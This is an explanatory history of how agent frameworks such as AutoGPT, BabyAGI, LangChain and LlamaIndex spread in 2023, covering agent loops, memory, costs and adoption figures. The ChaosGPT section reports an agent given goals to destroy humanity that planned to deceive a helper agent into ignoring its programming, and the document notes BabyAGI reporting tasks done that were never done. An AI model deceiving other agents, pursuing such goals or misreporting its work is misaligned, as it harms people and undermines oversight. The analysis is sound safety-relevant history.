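# How hobbyist agent and memory frameworks spread through open source in 2023 and 2024

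## What agent and memory frameworks add to a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. An agent framework is published, reusable code that turns a language model into an agent, which is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human input. A memory framework is code that stores information outside the model and adds the relevant parts to later prompts. Both kinds of framework existed by the end of 2022. They became famous in spring 2023, when the hobbyist programs AutoGPT and BabyAGI combined such code with OpenAI's new model GPT-4, and thousands of people copied the programs within weeks.

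The episode matters for AI safety because people outside OpenAI wrote code that gave the company's model part of its ability to act for long stretches without supervision. That ability is safety-relevant, meaning that it changes how much harm a model could do or how well people can oversee it. How much the outside code contributed, and who could have held that contribution back, depends on how the code and the model work together.

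### Why a chat model forgets

A chat model in early 2023 took in a text, produced a reply and kept nothing. ChatGPT seemed to remember the start of a conversation only because the software around the model sent the whole transcript again with each new question. Microsoft's *Work with chat completions models*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, states that "the model has no memory". GPT-4 also "does not learn from its experience", according to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch announcement of March 2023.

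The transcript also had to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can consider at once. Developers measure it in tokens, each about three quarters of a word by software developer Simon Willison's rule of thumb. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, had room for about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 had room for 8,192, or about 6,000 words, including both the prompt and the reply. A few customers got a version with room for 32,768 tokens.

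Microsoft's sample program handles the token limit crudely. It counts the tokens before each request, and if the transcript plus 250 tokens for the reply would reach 4,096, it deletes the oldest message and counts again. It never deletes the opening instructions, and it doesn't tell the model that anything is missing.

A bigger window was also expensive. The day after GPT-4's launch, Pike (2023) calculated in *32K of Context in Your Pocket* that filling the model's window a single time cost 24 cents and filling the large version cost $1.92. OpenAI has since built some of the missing memory itself, and from April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations (OpenAI, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). But OpenAI's *Conversation state*, its current guide for developers, still describes each request for text as "independent and stateless".

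### The agent loop

A scaffold is ordinary program code around the model that feeds it prompts, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results. For example, finding the square of the population of Paris takes two tools, a Wikipedia lookup and a calculator. The scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of permitted actions. The model generates a line of text calling for a lookup of Paris, then stops. The scaffold reads the line, fetches the entry, adds the population of 2,248,780 to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model then generates a line calling for that number to be multiplied by itself. The scaffold does the multiplication, adds the result and sends the prompt a third time, and the model writes out the answer, 5,057,011,488,400. Manson's *ReAct Prompting* records a run that ended in this figure.

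The model only wrote text. The scaffold looked things up and did the arithmetic, so its list of permitted actions determines what the agent can do. If a programmer adds "run this command on the computer" to the list, the same loop will run commands.

The code is short. Manson's example uses a prompt from Willison (2023), in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, which appeared on 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4. Willison opened by recalling the "popular nightmare scenario" in which an AI gets access to tools and breaks out of its surroundings, and went on: "Let's do that now!" For years afterwards people used the word "agent" for all sorts of things. The definition that Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, eventually settled on describes this same loop: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a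 goal." (An LLM is a large language model.)

Running an agent in a loop costs more than chatting, because every step resends all the earlier steps. If each step adds *k* tokens, *n* steps send *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 500 tokens a step, the fifteenth request is 7,500 tokens long, and the run has sent 60,000 tokens. At GPT-4's launch price of three cents per thousand prompt tokens, that costs $1.80, not counting the replies. The sixteenth request barely fits in the context window.

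GPT-3.5 was far cheaper. In the same month, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced that developers could use the ChatGPT version of the model for $0.002 per thousand tokens, a tenth of the price of the company's earlier GPT-3.5 models. Willison (2023), in *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*, repeated the writer Matt Webb's observation that this price cut made such loops much more affordable.

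The loop came from a research paper, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022), by a group at Princeton and Google. In it, a model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. Formally, the paper enlarges the set of actions open to the agent, *A*, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is everything expressible in language. A thought is an element of *L* that changes nothing in the outside world but stays in the prompt and so influences what the model writes next. For their main results, the researchers wrote a handful of solved examples by hand, six for one of the tests, and put them at the top of the prompt of PaLM, a large Google model, without any training.

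ReAct's results were more mixed than its later fame suggests. On fact-checking questions it scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for a model that reasoned without looking anything up. On questions that needed two or more Wikipedia passages it scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the failures on those harder questions. Without lookups, 56% of failures came from invented facts, and with ReAct none did. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, a problem AutoGPT users also ran into a few months later.

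ReAct did much better in a text-based household game, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed this performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms hurt the results. If this is right, ReAct is weak evidence that a model in a loop can plan, especially towards an open-ended goal for which nobody has written similar examples. The finding does not affect hobbyists' simpler use of the pattern, which was to get a model to request actions in a form that a program could read.

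LangChain packaged patterns like this for other programmers. Harrison Chase, who then worked at the start-up Robust Intelligence, released it on 24 October 2022. *LangChain's Second Birthday* (Chase, 2024) gives this date and the original tagline, to "connect LLMs to external sources of computation and data". In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls that it was a side project of perhaps 800 lines on a personal GitHub account. He had met people experimenting with language models at meetups and wrote down what their programs had in common.

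### Memory outside the model

An agent's loop fills the context window faster than a conversation does, and the agent may repeat early steps that are no longer in it. Frameworks usually save notes outside the model and put back only those relevant to the current step. Finding the relevant notes is difficult because a note and a question can be about the same thing without sharing a word.

Embeddings more or less solve this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model produces it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and those numbers have no tidy labels. The simplified embeddings in this example have only three, which stand for food, travel and office matters. An agent has saved three notes, and its user asks, "Which snacks should I buy for Friday?" The embedding of that question is (0.8, 0.3,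 0.1).

| Saved note | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is allergic to peanuts. | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.97 |
| The train leaves at 9:40. | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.46 |
| The printer has run out of toner. | (0.0, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.19 |

The last column is the cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The peanut note scores well above the others, though it shares no words with the question. The scaffold pastes it into the prompt above the question, and the model can now suggest something without nuts. A vector database stores embeddings and quickly finds the closest ones among thousands or millions.

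For longer documents, the software first cuts the text into chunks and embeds each one, as *Letting Chatbots See Your Data* describes for LlamaIndex, the best known of these early tools. None of this changes the model. Its "memory" is text in a database on somebody else's computer, and the model's developer cannot erase it.

The toy example makes the method look better than it is, because somebody had already saved the right note in a clear sentence. According to a Microsoft developer post on giving a chat program this sort of memory, the mechanism is relatively easy to build, and the hard part is saving the right data and retrieving it at the right moment.

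LlamaIndex started at the same company as LangChain. After a company hackathon in October 2022, Chase's teammate Jerry Liu was trying to feed large amounts of text to GPT-3, whose context window held 4,096 tokens. Latent Space's *RAG Is A Hack*, an interview with Liu, dates the first version, called GPT Tree Index, to 5 November. It used no embeddings. GPT-3 summarised chunks of text, then summarised the summaries, until they formed a tree. To answer a question, it started at the top and picked the most promising branch at each level. Liu wanted to see how far a language model could organise information by itself, and presented the result as an exercise. Concerns about cost and speed soon led to support for embeddings and vector databases, which was added in December, according to LlamaIndex (2023), the project's own history of its first year. The following June, in *Building the data framework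 for LLMs*, Liu (2023) described looking up the few closest entries in a vector database as a common way to build a chatbot.

### Who held each layer in March 2023

An agent of this kind needs six things, and in March 2023 they were in very different hands.

| Layer | Who held it | What a hobbyist could get |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | OpenAI, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Much weaker models to download, such as GPT-J from 2021 |
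| API access (the paid interface to a model on its owner's computers) | OpenAI | GPT-3.5 for a fee; GPT-4 after a waitlist |
| Scaffold code | Anyone with a copy | All of it |
| Memory store | The user | A file on disk, or a free vector database such as Chroma |
| Code hosting | Mainly GitHub, which Microsoft owns | A free account |
| Computing power | Microsoft's Azure cloud, for OpenAI's models | A home computer, enough for the scaffold |

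A chokepoint is a place where one party or a few could slow, limit or stop the spread of a capability. A lab keeps control of a capability as long as people who want it have to go through something the lab holds. By that standard GPT-4's weights were a firm chokepoint, since everyone else could reach them only through OpenAI's API. OpenAI could tighten or loosen that access. It wrote that at launch it capped GPT-4 customers at 200 requests and 40,000 tokens a minute by default. Those limits would still let an agent with a nearly full context window take five steps a minute. OpenAI had also just loosened access when it released the cheap GPT-3.5. It stopped reviewing developers' applications before launch, citing better automated monitoring.

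Nobody could restrict access to scaffold code once it was public. The code was useless without a model, so a laboratory that cut off access could halt every agent running on its models at once. But the code would survive and work with the next model. Chase counts the freedom to switch models among LangChain's main benefits, and each additional supplier weakens the control of any one of them. Anyone can still copy the frameworks from that spring, whereas OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API in October 2026 and nobody can download it.

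### Licences, stars, forks and dependencies

LangChain's short, permissive MIT licence made that copying legally easy. It lets anyone use, change, republish and sell the code for any purpose, provided that they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The author gives no warranty. The licence has no term for recalling copies, so an author who regretted a release could delete the original but could not withdraw the copies other people had already made.

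GitHub's counts of stars, forks and dependencies show different things about a public project, though people often treat them all as measures of use. A star is a one-click bookmark, which shows that somebody noticed the project, whether or not they ever ran it. A fork is a user's own copy of the code on GitHub. Some forks grow into new programs, but many never change, and the count leaves out anyone who downloads the code without forking it. A dependency is a stronger sign of use, because it means another program lists the project among the software it needs and may break without it. GitHub's count leaves out the dependencies of private code.

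These measures can differ widely. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that more than 100 open-source agent frameworks had a total of over 400,000 stars and 70,000 forks, or nearly six stars for every fork. After examining 1,575 agent projects and related discussions, they advised developers to choose a framework by its maintenance and its adoption in real projects, and to give less weight to short-term popularity. Contributor density, the number of code contributors per 1,000 stars, is a similar rough check. A project with 20,000 stars and 100 contributors has a density of 5.

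LlamaIndex had 16,000 stars by June 2023, Liu reported. By November, according to LlamaIndex's own figures, more than 450 people had contributed code and nearly 3,000 open-source projects depended on it. In an early description of the package, LlamaIndex listed three main requirements, including LangChain and OpenAI's software for calling its models.

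## How AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked, March and April 2023

LangChain and LlamaIndex gave programmers parts to build with, while AutoGPT and BabyAGI were complete programs that started working on a goal once a user typed it in. Both began as side projects, and neither creator was an AI researcher.

### Who made them, and when

Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote AutoGPT, graduated in game development from Edinburgh Napier University in 2020 and had made a gravity simulator and a virtual-reality game, according to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Toran Bruce Richards*. His company, Significant Gravitas, applied techniques from games to other fields. At first he only wanted a program to email him the day's AI news, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*. He found that existing models struggled with tasks that needed long-term planning, so he wrote AutoGPT to get around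 that.

According to OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat*, Richards published the code to widen access to powerful AI and keep companies from monopolising it. Holding it back for safety reasons would have meant giving up part of the project's purpose.

Yohei Nakajima, who made BabyAGI, was a partner at Untapped Capital, a small venture capital firm. He later described himself on the project's page as someone "who has never held a job as a developer" (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an open-source index). In Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself*, he calls his coding projects an "incredibly fun hobby".

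Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared*, reported that Nakajima had seen people use ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and thought GPT-4 might be able to run a whole company. Nakajima told Fast Company that he wanted to automate his own routine research, and that he modelled the program on his working day, in which he did the first task on his list, added tasks as they came up, and reordered the list at night. The two accounts are compatible, and the second is a fair description of how the program works.

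GitHub records copied by Ecosyste.ms show that Richards created the AutoGPT repository on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's launch, and that it was once named "entrepreneur-gpt". Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* also dates the first version to 16 March. That version was meant to test whether GPT-4 could succeed in business. The general-purpose program made its public debut on 30 March, when Richards posted a demonstration video, pointed people to the free code and announced, "You can now give the AI whatever task you like!" Kahn wrote that Richards uploaded AutoGPT that day, and most people use that date.

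Nakajima described his agent on Twitter on 28 March, and a friend who saw the post came up with the name BabyAGI. Nakajima wrote that he didn't mean to imply the program was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The repository for the shortened version dates from 00:40 UTC on 3 April, the afternoon of 2 April in Seattle, where he lived. Working public versions of both programs existed within three weeks of GPT-4's launch.

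### BabyAGI: a to-do list in a loop

The published script was 140 lines long, and only 105 of those were code, by Nakajima's count in the README (the page of instructions) of *babyagi*. The user supplied an objective and a first task. The script then repeated these steps:

1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Send the model the objective and the task, along with stored results that might be relevant. The model replies with text, which counts as the result.
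3. Store the result as an embedding in Pinecone, a commercial vector database.
4. Send the model the objective, the latest result and the tasks still waiting, and ask for new tasks.
5. Ask the model to put the whole list in order of importance, then go back to the first step.

The code refers to the functions behind steps 2, 4 and 5 as "agents", but each one only fills in a prompt and sends it to the same model. The default was GPT-3.5, which was cheap, but users could switch to GPT-4. The script soon also worked with Llama, a Meta model that people could run on their own computers.

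BabyAGI gave the model the objective, the current task and a few retrieved notes, but never a transcript of the run, so the prompt for carrying out a task stayed short however long the program had been running. As long as the task list also stayed short, BabyAGI's total token count grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks, rather than with the square of the number of steps as in the simple agent loop. However, the model received information about earlier work only if the database search found it.

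BabyAGI also had no tools. Its model could add "contact ten suppliers" to the list and later write a paragraph about having contacted them, but nothing in the script could send an email. In the *ReAct* paper's terms, it had thoughts but no actions. LangChain's developers soon rebuilt the program with their own framework, and their *BabyAGI User Guide* introduces it as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". A later LangChain guide, *BabyAGI*, includes an example without tools that produces a good task list but no concrete results. To fix this, LangChain's team and others gave the execution step a web search or some other tool within two weeks.

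Nakajima's fuller March version had used GPT-4 and LangChain. GPT-4 wrote the article he published about it, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, from his code. The article has a long passage on risks, including the thought experiment of an AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips, and it proposes adding a "security and safety agent" to check inputs and outputs. The 140-line script had no such component. Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East that other developers added moderation functions to their own versions, but users were free to leave them out.

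### AutoGPT: a model with a list of commands

The user gave AutoGPT a name for the agent, a description of its role and up to five goals, which AutoGPT put at the top of a long prompt. A blogger captured the whole prompt on 18 April and published it in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023). The agent in that run was named "Entrepreneur-GPT". Its role was to develop and run businesses, and its first goal was "Increase net worth".

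The prompt next listed 19 commands. Some searched Google or opened a web page to answer a question about it. Others wrote, read, searched and deleted files, generated an image, or started a second agent on GPT-3.5 and sent it messages. One command did nothing, and another was for shutting down. The two most powerful ran a Python file and a shell command (an instruction typed directly to the operating system). With those two, the model could write a program to do something missing from the list, and then run it.

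The model had to answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. One group of fields held its "thoughts": an idea, the reasoning behind it, a short plan, a criticism of its own work and a sentence for the user. The other group held a single command and its details. The scaffold carried out only the command, but the model wrote its criticism first, so a useful criticism could lead to a better command. As in ReAct, the thoughts also went into later prompts.

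Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared this kind of design to a computer in a 2 April tweet preserved on Know Your Meme. He wrote that one call to GPT is like one instruction, and that people can string calls together into programs. In this comparison, the context window is working memory, and the scaffold moves information in and out of it.

AutoGPT kept information available to the model in three ways. Recent messages stayed in the prompt while there was room. The instructions gave the model a limit of about 4,000 words of "short term memory" and told it to save anything important to files immediately. The scaffold also kept a long-term memory and pasted matching entries into the prompt under the line "This reminds you of these events from your past". This memory was stored by default in a file on the user's computer, with Pinecone and two other databases as options, but the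 project dropped all three databases within a few months.

### Approval and continuous mode

AutoGPT normally needed its user's approval before carrying out a command. After each reply, it displayed the model's thoughts and the proposed command. According to Auto-GPT's April README, the user could then type "y" to approve one command, "y -10" to approve the next ten, "n" to quit, or comments for the model.

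The approval prompt protected users who read the screen, because they could see the model's stated reasons for a shell command and stop it before it ran. But a user who approved ten commands in advance was approving about nine that the model hadn't written yet, and a tired user could press "y" without reading.

In continuous mode, which the user turned on by starting the program with "--continuous", it carried out every command without asking for approval until the model shut it down or someone pressed Ctrl+C. The README warned that the mode was "potentially dangerous" and might cause the AI to "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". It also recommended a virtual machine, a sealed-off simulated computer, for tasks that needed strong security, but the program did not require one.

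AutoGPT gave the model essentially the same instructions whether or not a person was approving each step. It told the model to make decisions "independently" and listed "No user assistance" among its constraints. Human oversight therefore depended entirely on a few lines of scaffold code on the user's machine. Richards chose a cautious default, but he could not make anyone keep it. Even if he had left out continuous mode, a competent programmer could have added it by deleting the pause for approval.

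### One small goal in both programs

The April 2023 blog post *Auto-GPT* gives a manageable example. The agent's role is to find the next event on the web and invent an original recipe for it. Its goals are to invent the recipe, save it to a file and shut down. The comparison below shows how the two designs would handle this task, taking BabyAGI in its original form and assuming that the models make no avoidable mistakes.

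| Stage | AutoGPT | BabyAGI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the event | Searches Google, opens a result and extracts the answer, say Easter | Has the model name an event from its training data |
| Invent the recipe | The model writes it as part of a command to save a file | The model writes it as the result of a task |
| Save it | The scaffold creates the file | The text goes into Pinecone, and no file appears |
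| Stop | The model issues the shutdown command | The script goes on creating tasks until the user stops it |

AutoGPT could finish a task in four steps: search, browse, write and shut down. At each step, the user saw the command and pressed "y" to approve it. The prompt included the current date, so the model could identify which event came next.

BabyAGI's first task might be to draw up a task list, with sensible entries such as "identify the next event" and "save the recipe". The model would have to guess the event because it had no web access and, going by the README's description, its prompt did not include the date. For the saving task, its output might well state that the recipe had been saved. The script could not check this, so it would store the false statement with the true results and might later retrieve it as fact. It would then prompt the model for more tasks, and the model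 could always add another, such as a wine list, even though the recipe was finished.

### What a run cost

At launch, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. An AutoGPT run of 50 steps, with 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per step, would use 300,000 input tokens ($9.00) and 25,000 output tokens ($1.50). The run would cost $10.50, or 21 cents per step.

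Most of that money went to resending text the model had already received. AutoGPT's fixed instructions alone were roughly 1,000 tokens long, so sending them 50 times cost about $1.50, as much as everything the model wrote. Richards's project asked for donations, saying that a full day of development could cost $20, which would pay for about 95 steps at 21 cents each.

AutoGPT also had a GPT-3.5-only mode for people without access to GPT-4. The 6,000-token prompts in this example wouldn't have fit in GPT-3.5's context window, but 50 steps that each filled the window would have cost about 41 cents at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens. BabyAGI made three calls for every task. At 1,000 tokens per call, 50 tasks on GPT-3.5 would have cost 30 cents, plus a little for the embeddings.

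These sums are small for a run that ends, but some runs didn't. OpenAI's default cap of 40,000 tokens a minute allowed six of the GPT-4 steps above per minute, so an agent stuck in continuous mode could in principle spend about $76 an hour. That is an upper limit, since the model needed time to write each reply. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk of these programs, and that it was easy to imagine versions that people would find hard to control. Auto-GPT users were advised to set a spending limit with OpenAI, which would also have stopped a runaway agent once it reached the limit.

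### Why the agents got stuck

The developer Sully Omar was working on an agent to research the market for waterproof shoes, but it strayed into researching shoelaces. Such agents "get confused," he told Fast Company Middle East in April 2023. "They're not able to understand 'I've done this—I'm going in a loop.'" A user on AutoGPT's discussion forum reported that it gathered information, wrote a share-trading program and tested it on past data, but always crashed before finishing. The user said every large project they tried ended in a bug or a loop.

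The loops result from the agents' design, because a language model tends to give similar replies to similar prompts. Suppose an agent searches for something, finds nothing useful and moves on. Once the record of that search drops out of the context window, the prompt looks much as it did before the search, so the model is likely to generate the same search again. Long-term memory only partly helps, because a similarity search finds notes on the same subject without showing which is newest or whether the recorded action worked.

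AutoGPT also worked around the short context window by letting the model save notes to files. The model had to issue a command to save a fact while the fact was still in the prompt, and another to read the right file many steps later. If the prompt no longer contained any hint that the file existed, the model was unlikely to look for it.

BabyAGI was especially prone to drifting because it generated each new batch of tasks from the last result. A stray remark about laces in a report on shoes could become a task, and the result of that task could produce three more. The list could also grow faster than the program worked through it, a risk mentioned in Nakajima's GPT-written article. If every finished task leads to three new ones, the list grows by two each round, so a run that starts with one task has 101 waiting after 50 rounds. The reordering step was supposed to keep the important tasks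 at the top, but the same model both created and ordered the tasks.

Errors compounded for a similar reason. A person using a chatbot reads each answer and can object, but these programs fed the model's output back to the same model, which mostly accepted what was in the prompt. AutoGPT's self-criticism field could catch a clumsy plan but was much less useful against a false assumption, because the model criticised the plan using the same information it had used to write it. In a September 2023 list of reasons for failure, an Auto-GPT maintainer wrote that agents often did not recognise that an action had failed and carried on "as if all is fine", which could lead to invented facts.

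This matters more for agents than for chatbots because a model that seems reliable over one exchange can fail most of the time over 50. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the run, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 95% chance of success at each step, a 50-step run succeeds about 8% of the time, and with a 99% chance it succeeds about 61% of the time. The formula can underestimate an agent's success because agents recover from some mistakes, but other mistakes make the next one more likely.

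The maintainer's list of causes for these failures includes problems with both the scaffold, which anybody could improve, and the model, which only OpenAI could. Bloated prompts and unhelpful error messages were problems in the code. But the maintainer also found that, with no change to the code, GPT-4 was better than the cheaper model at complex tasks and at coping with setbacks. The maintainer was optimistic about what hobbyists could do, writing that when an agent passed one of the project's test challenges 30% to 80% of the time, getting it above 95% was "probably a matter of minor prompt optimization". That may be right, but a goal made up of 20 such challenges would still fail nearly two times in three at 95% each. Better scaffolds could raise the success rate on short tasks, but long ones probably had to wait for better models.

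### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, six days after Richards's demonstration, somebody posted a video of an agent called ChaosGPT. According to The Decoder, it was a modified copy of AutoGPT that ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary paid API. Its user had given it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals: to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and live forever. The Quint reported that when the user switched on continuous mode, the standard warning appeared first.

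Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes what followed. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1961. It generated a plan to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second GPT-3.5 agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then produced a plan to deceive the second agent and instruct it to ignore its programming. This didn't work, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

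When Vice published its article, the agent's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. It had not obtained a weapon or anything that would help make one, nor had it gained money, computing power or an ally. The video received more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

If The Decoder was right about the model, GPT-3.5 both planned to destroy humanity and refused to help with the plan. The most likely explanation is that the two agents had different prompts. The main agent's prompt cast the model as a villain at every step, while AutoGPT started the helper with only a short prompt that the main agent wrote. OpenAI's safety training apparently worked when the model received a bare request but failed when the prompt gave it a role and a list of goals. This is a weakness in relying on the model to refuse, because the scaffold's user writes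 the role.

The run also does not show that the model wanted any of this. A person chose the goals, and the model produced text to fit them, much as it would for a character in a story. Unlike with a story, the scaffold carried out the commands in the text. The harm the model could do depended on what those commands could reach and how well it used them, and in April 2023 it used them badly.

*AI Safety Newsletter #2*, published that month by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, similarly concluded that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to do more than tweet. It warned instead about later systems, citing the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious of them decides for everyone. If AI that could cause severe harm became available in the same way, one person asking for the harm would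 be enough. ChaosGPT is good evidence that someone would ask, even if this person was probably joking, though it is poor evidence about how soon such an AI might exist.

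## How the projects were copied and adapted, April to July 2023

ChaosGPT was one of thousands of modified copies of AutoGPT. On 14 April 2023, nine days after the ChaosGPT video appeared, AutoGPT had 8,177 forks, according to Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023), a regular list of popular GitHub projects. Other programmers were rewriting AutoGPT and BabyAGI from scratch, and GitHub doesn't count these versions as forks.

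### AutoGPT's growth by date

A project's GitHub page shows only its current totals, so the early figures here come from lists and newsletters of the time. Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023), one issue of a daily email about GitHub, recorded 2,104 stars for AutoGPT on 2 April, including 1,509 gained that day. The project had only about 600 the day before, more than two weeks after Richards created the repository.

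According to the venture capital firm Sequoia, AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on 21 April, more than the Go programming language had. In *The Future of Work*, a conference talk that October, Richards and Naihin (2023) reported 150,000. The latest figures in the table come from *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026) on Star History, a site that charts the growth of GitHub projects.

| Date | Stars | Forks | Source |
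|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2023 | 2,104 | – | Changelog Nightly |
| 6 April 2023 | 13,366 | – | Changelog Nightly |
| 9 April 2023 | 19,394 | – | Changelog Nightly |
| 10 April 2023 | 22,035 | – | Changelog Nightly |
| 12 April 2023 | 35,559 | – | Changelog Nightly |
| 14 April 2023 | 59,090 | 8,177 | Tech Garden |
| 15 April 2023 | 67,717 | 9,729 | Tech Garden |
| 21 April 2023 | over 100,000 | – | Sequoia |
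| October 2023 | 150,000 | – | Richards and Naihin |
| Spring 2024 | 161,310 | 42,098 | Ecosyste.ms |
| 1 November 2026 | 187,900 | 45,900 | Star History |

The project's stars doubled about every two and a half days between 2 and 15 April, but the growth came in two surges. The project gained nearly 2,900 stars a day from 3 to 5 April. The daily gain had fallen to 1,764 by 9 April, Easter Sunday, then rose to about 6,650 on 11 April and 6,870 on 12 April. The project gained about 23,500 more stars over the next two days.

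*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15 agent frameworks, reports that AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, about three fifths of the stars it had by March 2026. It gained 1,231 in the busiest hour, more than the gain of 826 that Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026) shows for the 61 days to 27 November 2026.

Forks came later than stars. From 15 April 2023 to spring 2024, the number of stars grew 2.4-fold and the number of forks 4.3-fold. People kept copying the code after the rush of attention had passed, though the counts don't measure how many of them ran it.

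Far fewer people contributed to AutoGPT than forked it. It had more than 460 contributors according to the October talk, and Star History's count for November 2026 was 868, or about one for every 53 forks. Even so, the maintainers struggled to keep up with the proposed changes. Auto-GPT's release list dates version 0.3.0 to 2 May, twelve days after the previous release, and according to the release notes the project had taken in 275 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) in that time. Naihin, an engineer on the project, recalled that the team at first had no way to know whether such proposals were good, so it built a benchmark to test them.

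### How the news travelled

Richards's demonstration video had only about 10,600 views after two weeks, according to Know Your Meme's Auto-GPT page. Karpathy's tweet about it on 2 April did much better, with 4,700 likes in ten days. On 3 April AutoGPT reached the top of GitHub's trending page, a public ranking of projects attracting unusual attention. A project that gains stars quickly gets a place on the page, where more people see it and star it.

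Press coverage followed on 4 April with an article in Motherboard, Vice's technology section. On 12 April, a day after the second surge began, AutoGPT trended on Twitter with more than 6,600 tweets. The project's rise on GitHub probably prompted some of those tweets, but AutoGPT gained stars even faster over the next two days, which suggests that people also found the code through Twitter.

Much of what people shared was video. Kahn described clips of BabyAGI looking for sales prospects and reported that others had used AutoGPT to research products and prepare for podcasts. Such clips promoted the projects well but were weak evidence of what the agents could do, because people chose which runs to post and were unlikely to choose one that got stuck in a loop.

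Newcomers could get help and swap ideas on Discord, a group chat service. AutoGPT's online community had 47,000 members by October, about a hundred times the number of people who had contributed code.

In April 2023 the venture capital firm Decibel compiled the *GenOs Index*, which ranked 30 open-source generative AI projects by the stars they had gained in 90 days. Eighteen of the 30, including AutoGPT in first place, had not been on the previous month's list, and the median age of the new entrants was 41 days. A ranking by recent stars favours new and fashionable projects, and Decibel had only one earlier edition for comparison. Still, anyone who reviewed the leading projects for safety once a month would have found that most of the list had changed.

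### What the derivatives changed

BabyAGI's page linked to a list of projects it had inspired. Finxter's *26 Insane Auto-GPT and Baby AGI Alternatives You Ought to Try* reproduces 26 entries, ranging from a version for the workplace chat program Slack to a small role-playing game with an AI character.

AgentGPT, the best known of them, required no installation. Its creators, Asim Shrestha, Adam Watkins and Srijan Subedi, were building a tool to help engineers fix software failures when AutoGPT and BabyAGI became popular. Those programs ran in a terminal, a window for typed commands, which made them hard for non-technical people to try. The three created AgentGPT's repository on 7 April. They rewrote a BabyAGI-style loop in TypeScript, a language common on websites, to run in the user's browser.

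In Decibel's *AgentGPT*, an interview from about two and a half months later, the creators reported more than 100,000 users in the first week. By then, they had over 10,000 daily users and an OpenAI bill of about $1,000 a day, or at most ten cents per daily user. The project had 24,000 stars and nearly 50 contributors, one of whom had made it available in 20 more languages.

AgentGPT's owners could have shut down the website for all its users, and OpenAI could have done much the same by closing the account that paid for the model. But the code was also public. Tech Garden recorded 6,553 forks and 20,242 stars for AgentGPT on 1 May, or about one fork for every three stars, compared with one for every seven for BabyAGI.

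LangChain's developers rebuilt AutoGPT and BabyAGI inside their library and announced the new versions on 18 April, according to Plushcap's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* (2023). LangChain explained that they had reproduced the prompts and the loop and made them work with the library's existing connections to models, vector databases and tools. A programmer could then change the model's supplier without rewriting the agent. LangChain filed the new code under "experimental", but it made the designs available to programmers who already used the library and might never have downloaded the originals.

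Five of the 26 projects on Finxter's list were translations of BabyAGI from Python into Swift, JavaScript, TypeScript, Perl and C#. Scaladex describes a later Scala version as a line-by-line port. These ports added little to what the agent could do, but they let programmers build it into software that didn't use Python. Some attracted almost no attention; the Scala version had eight stars and one fork when Ecosyste.ms recorded it.

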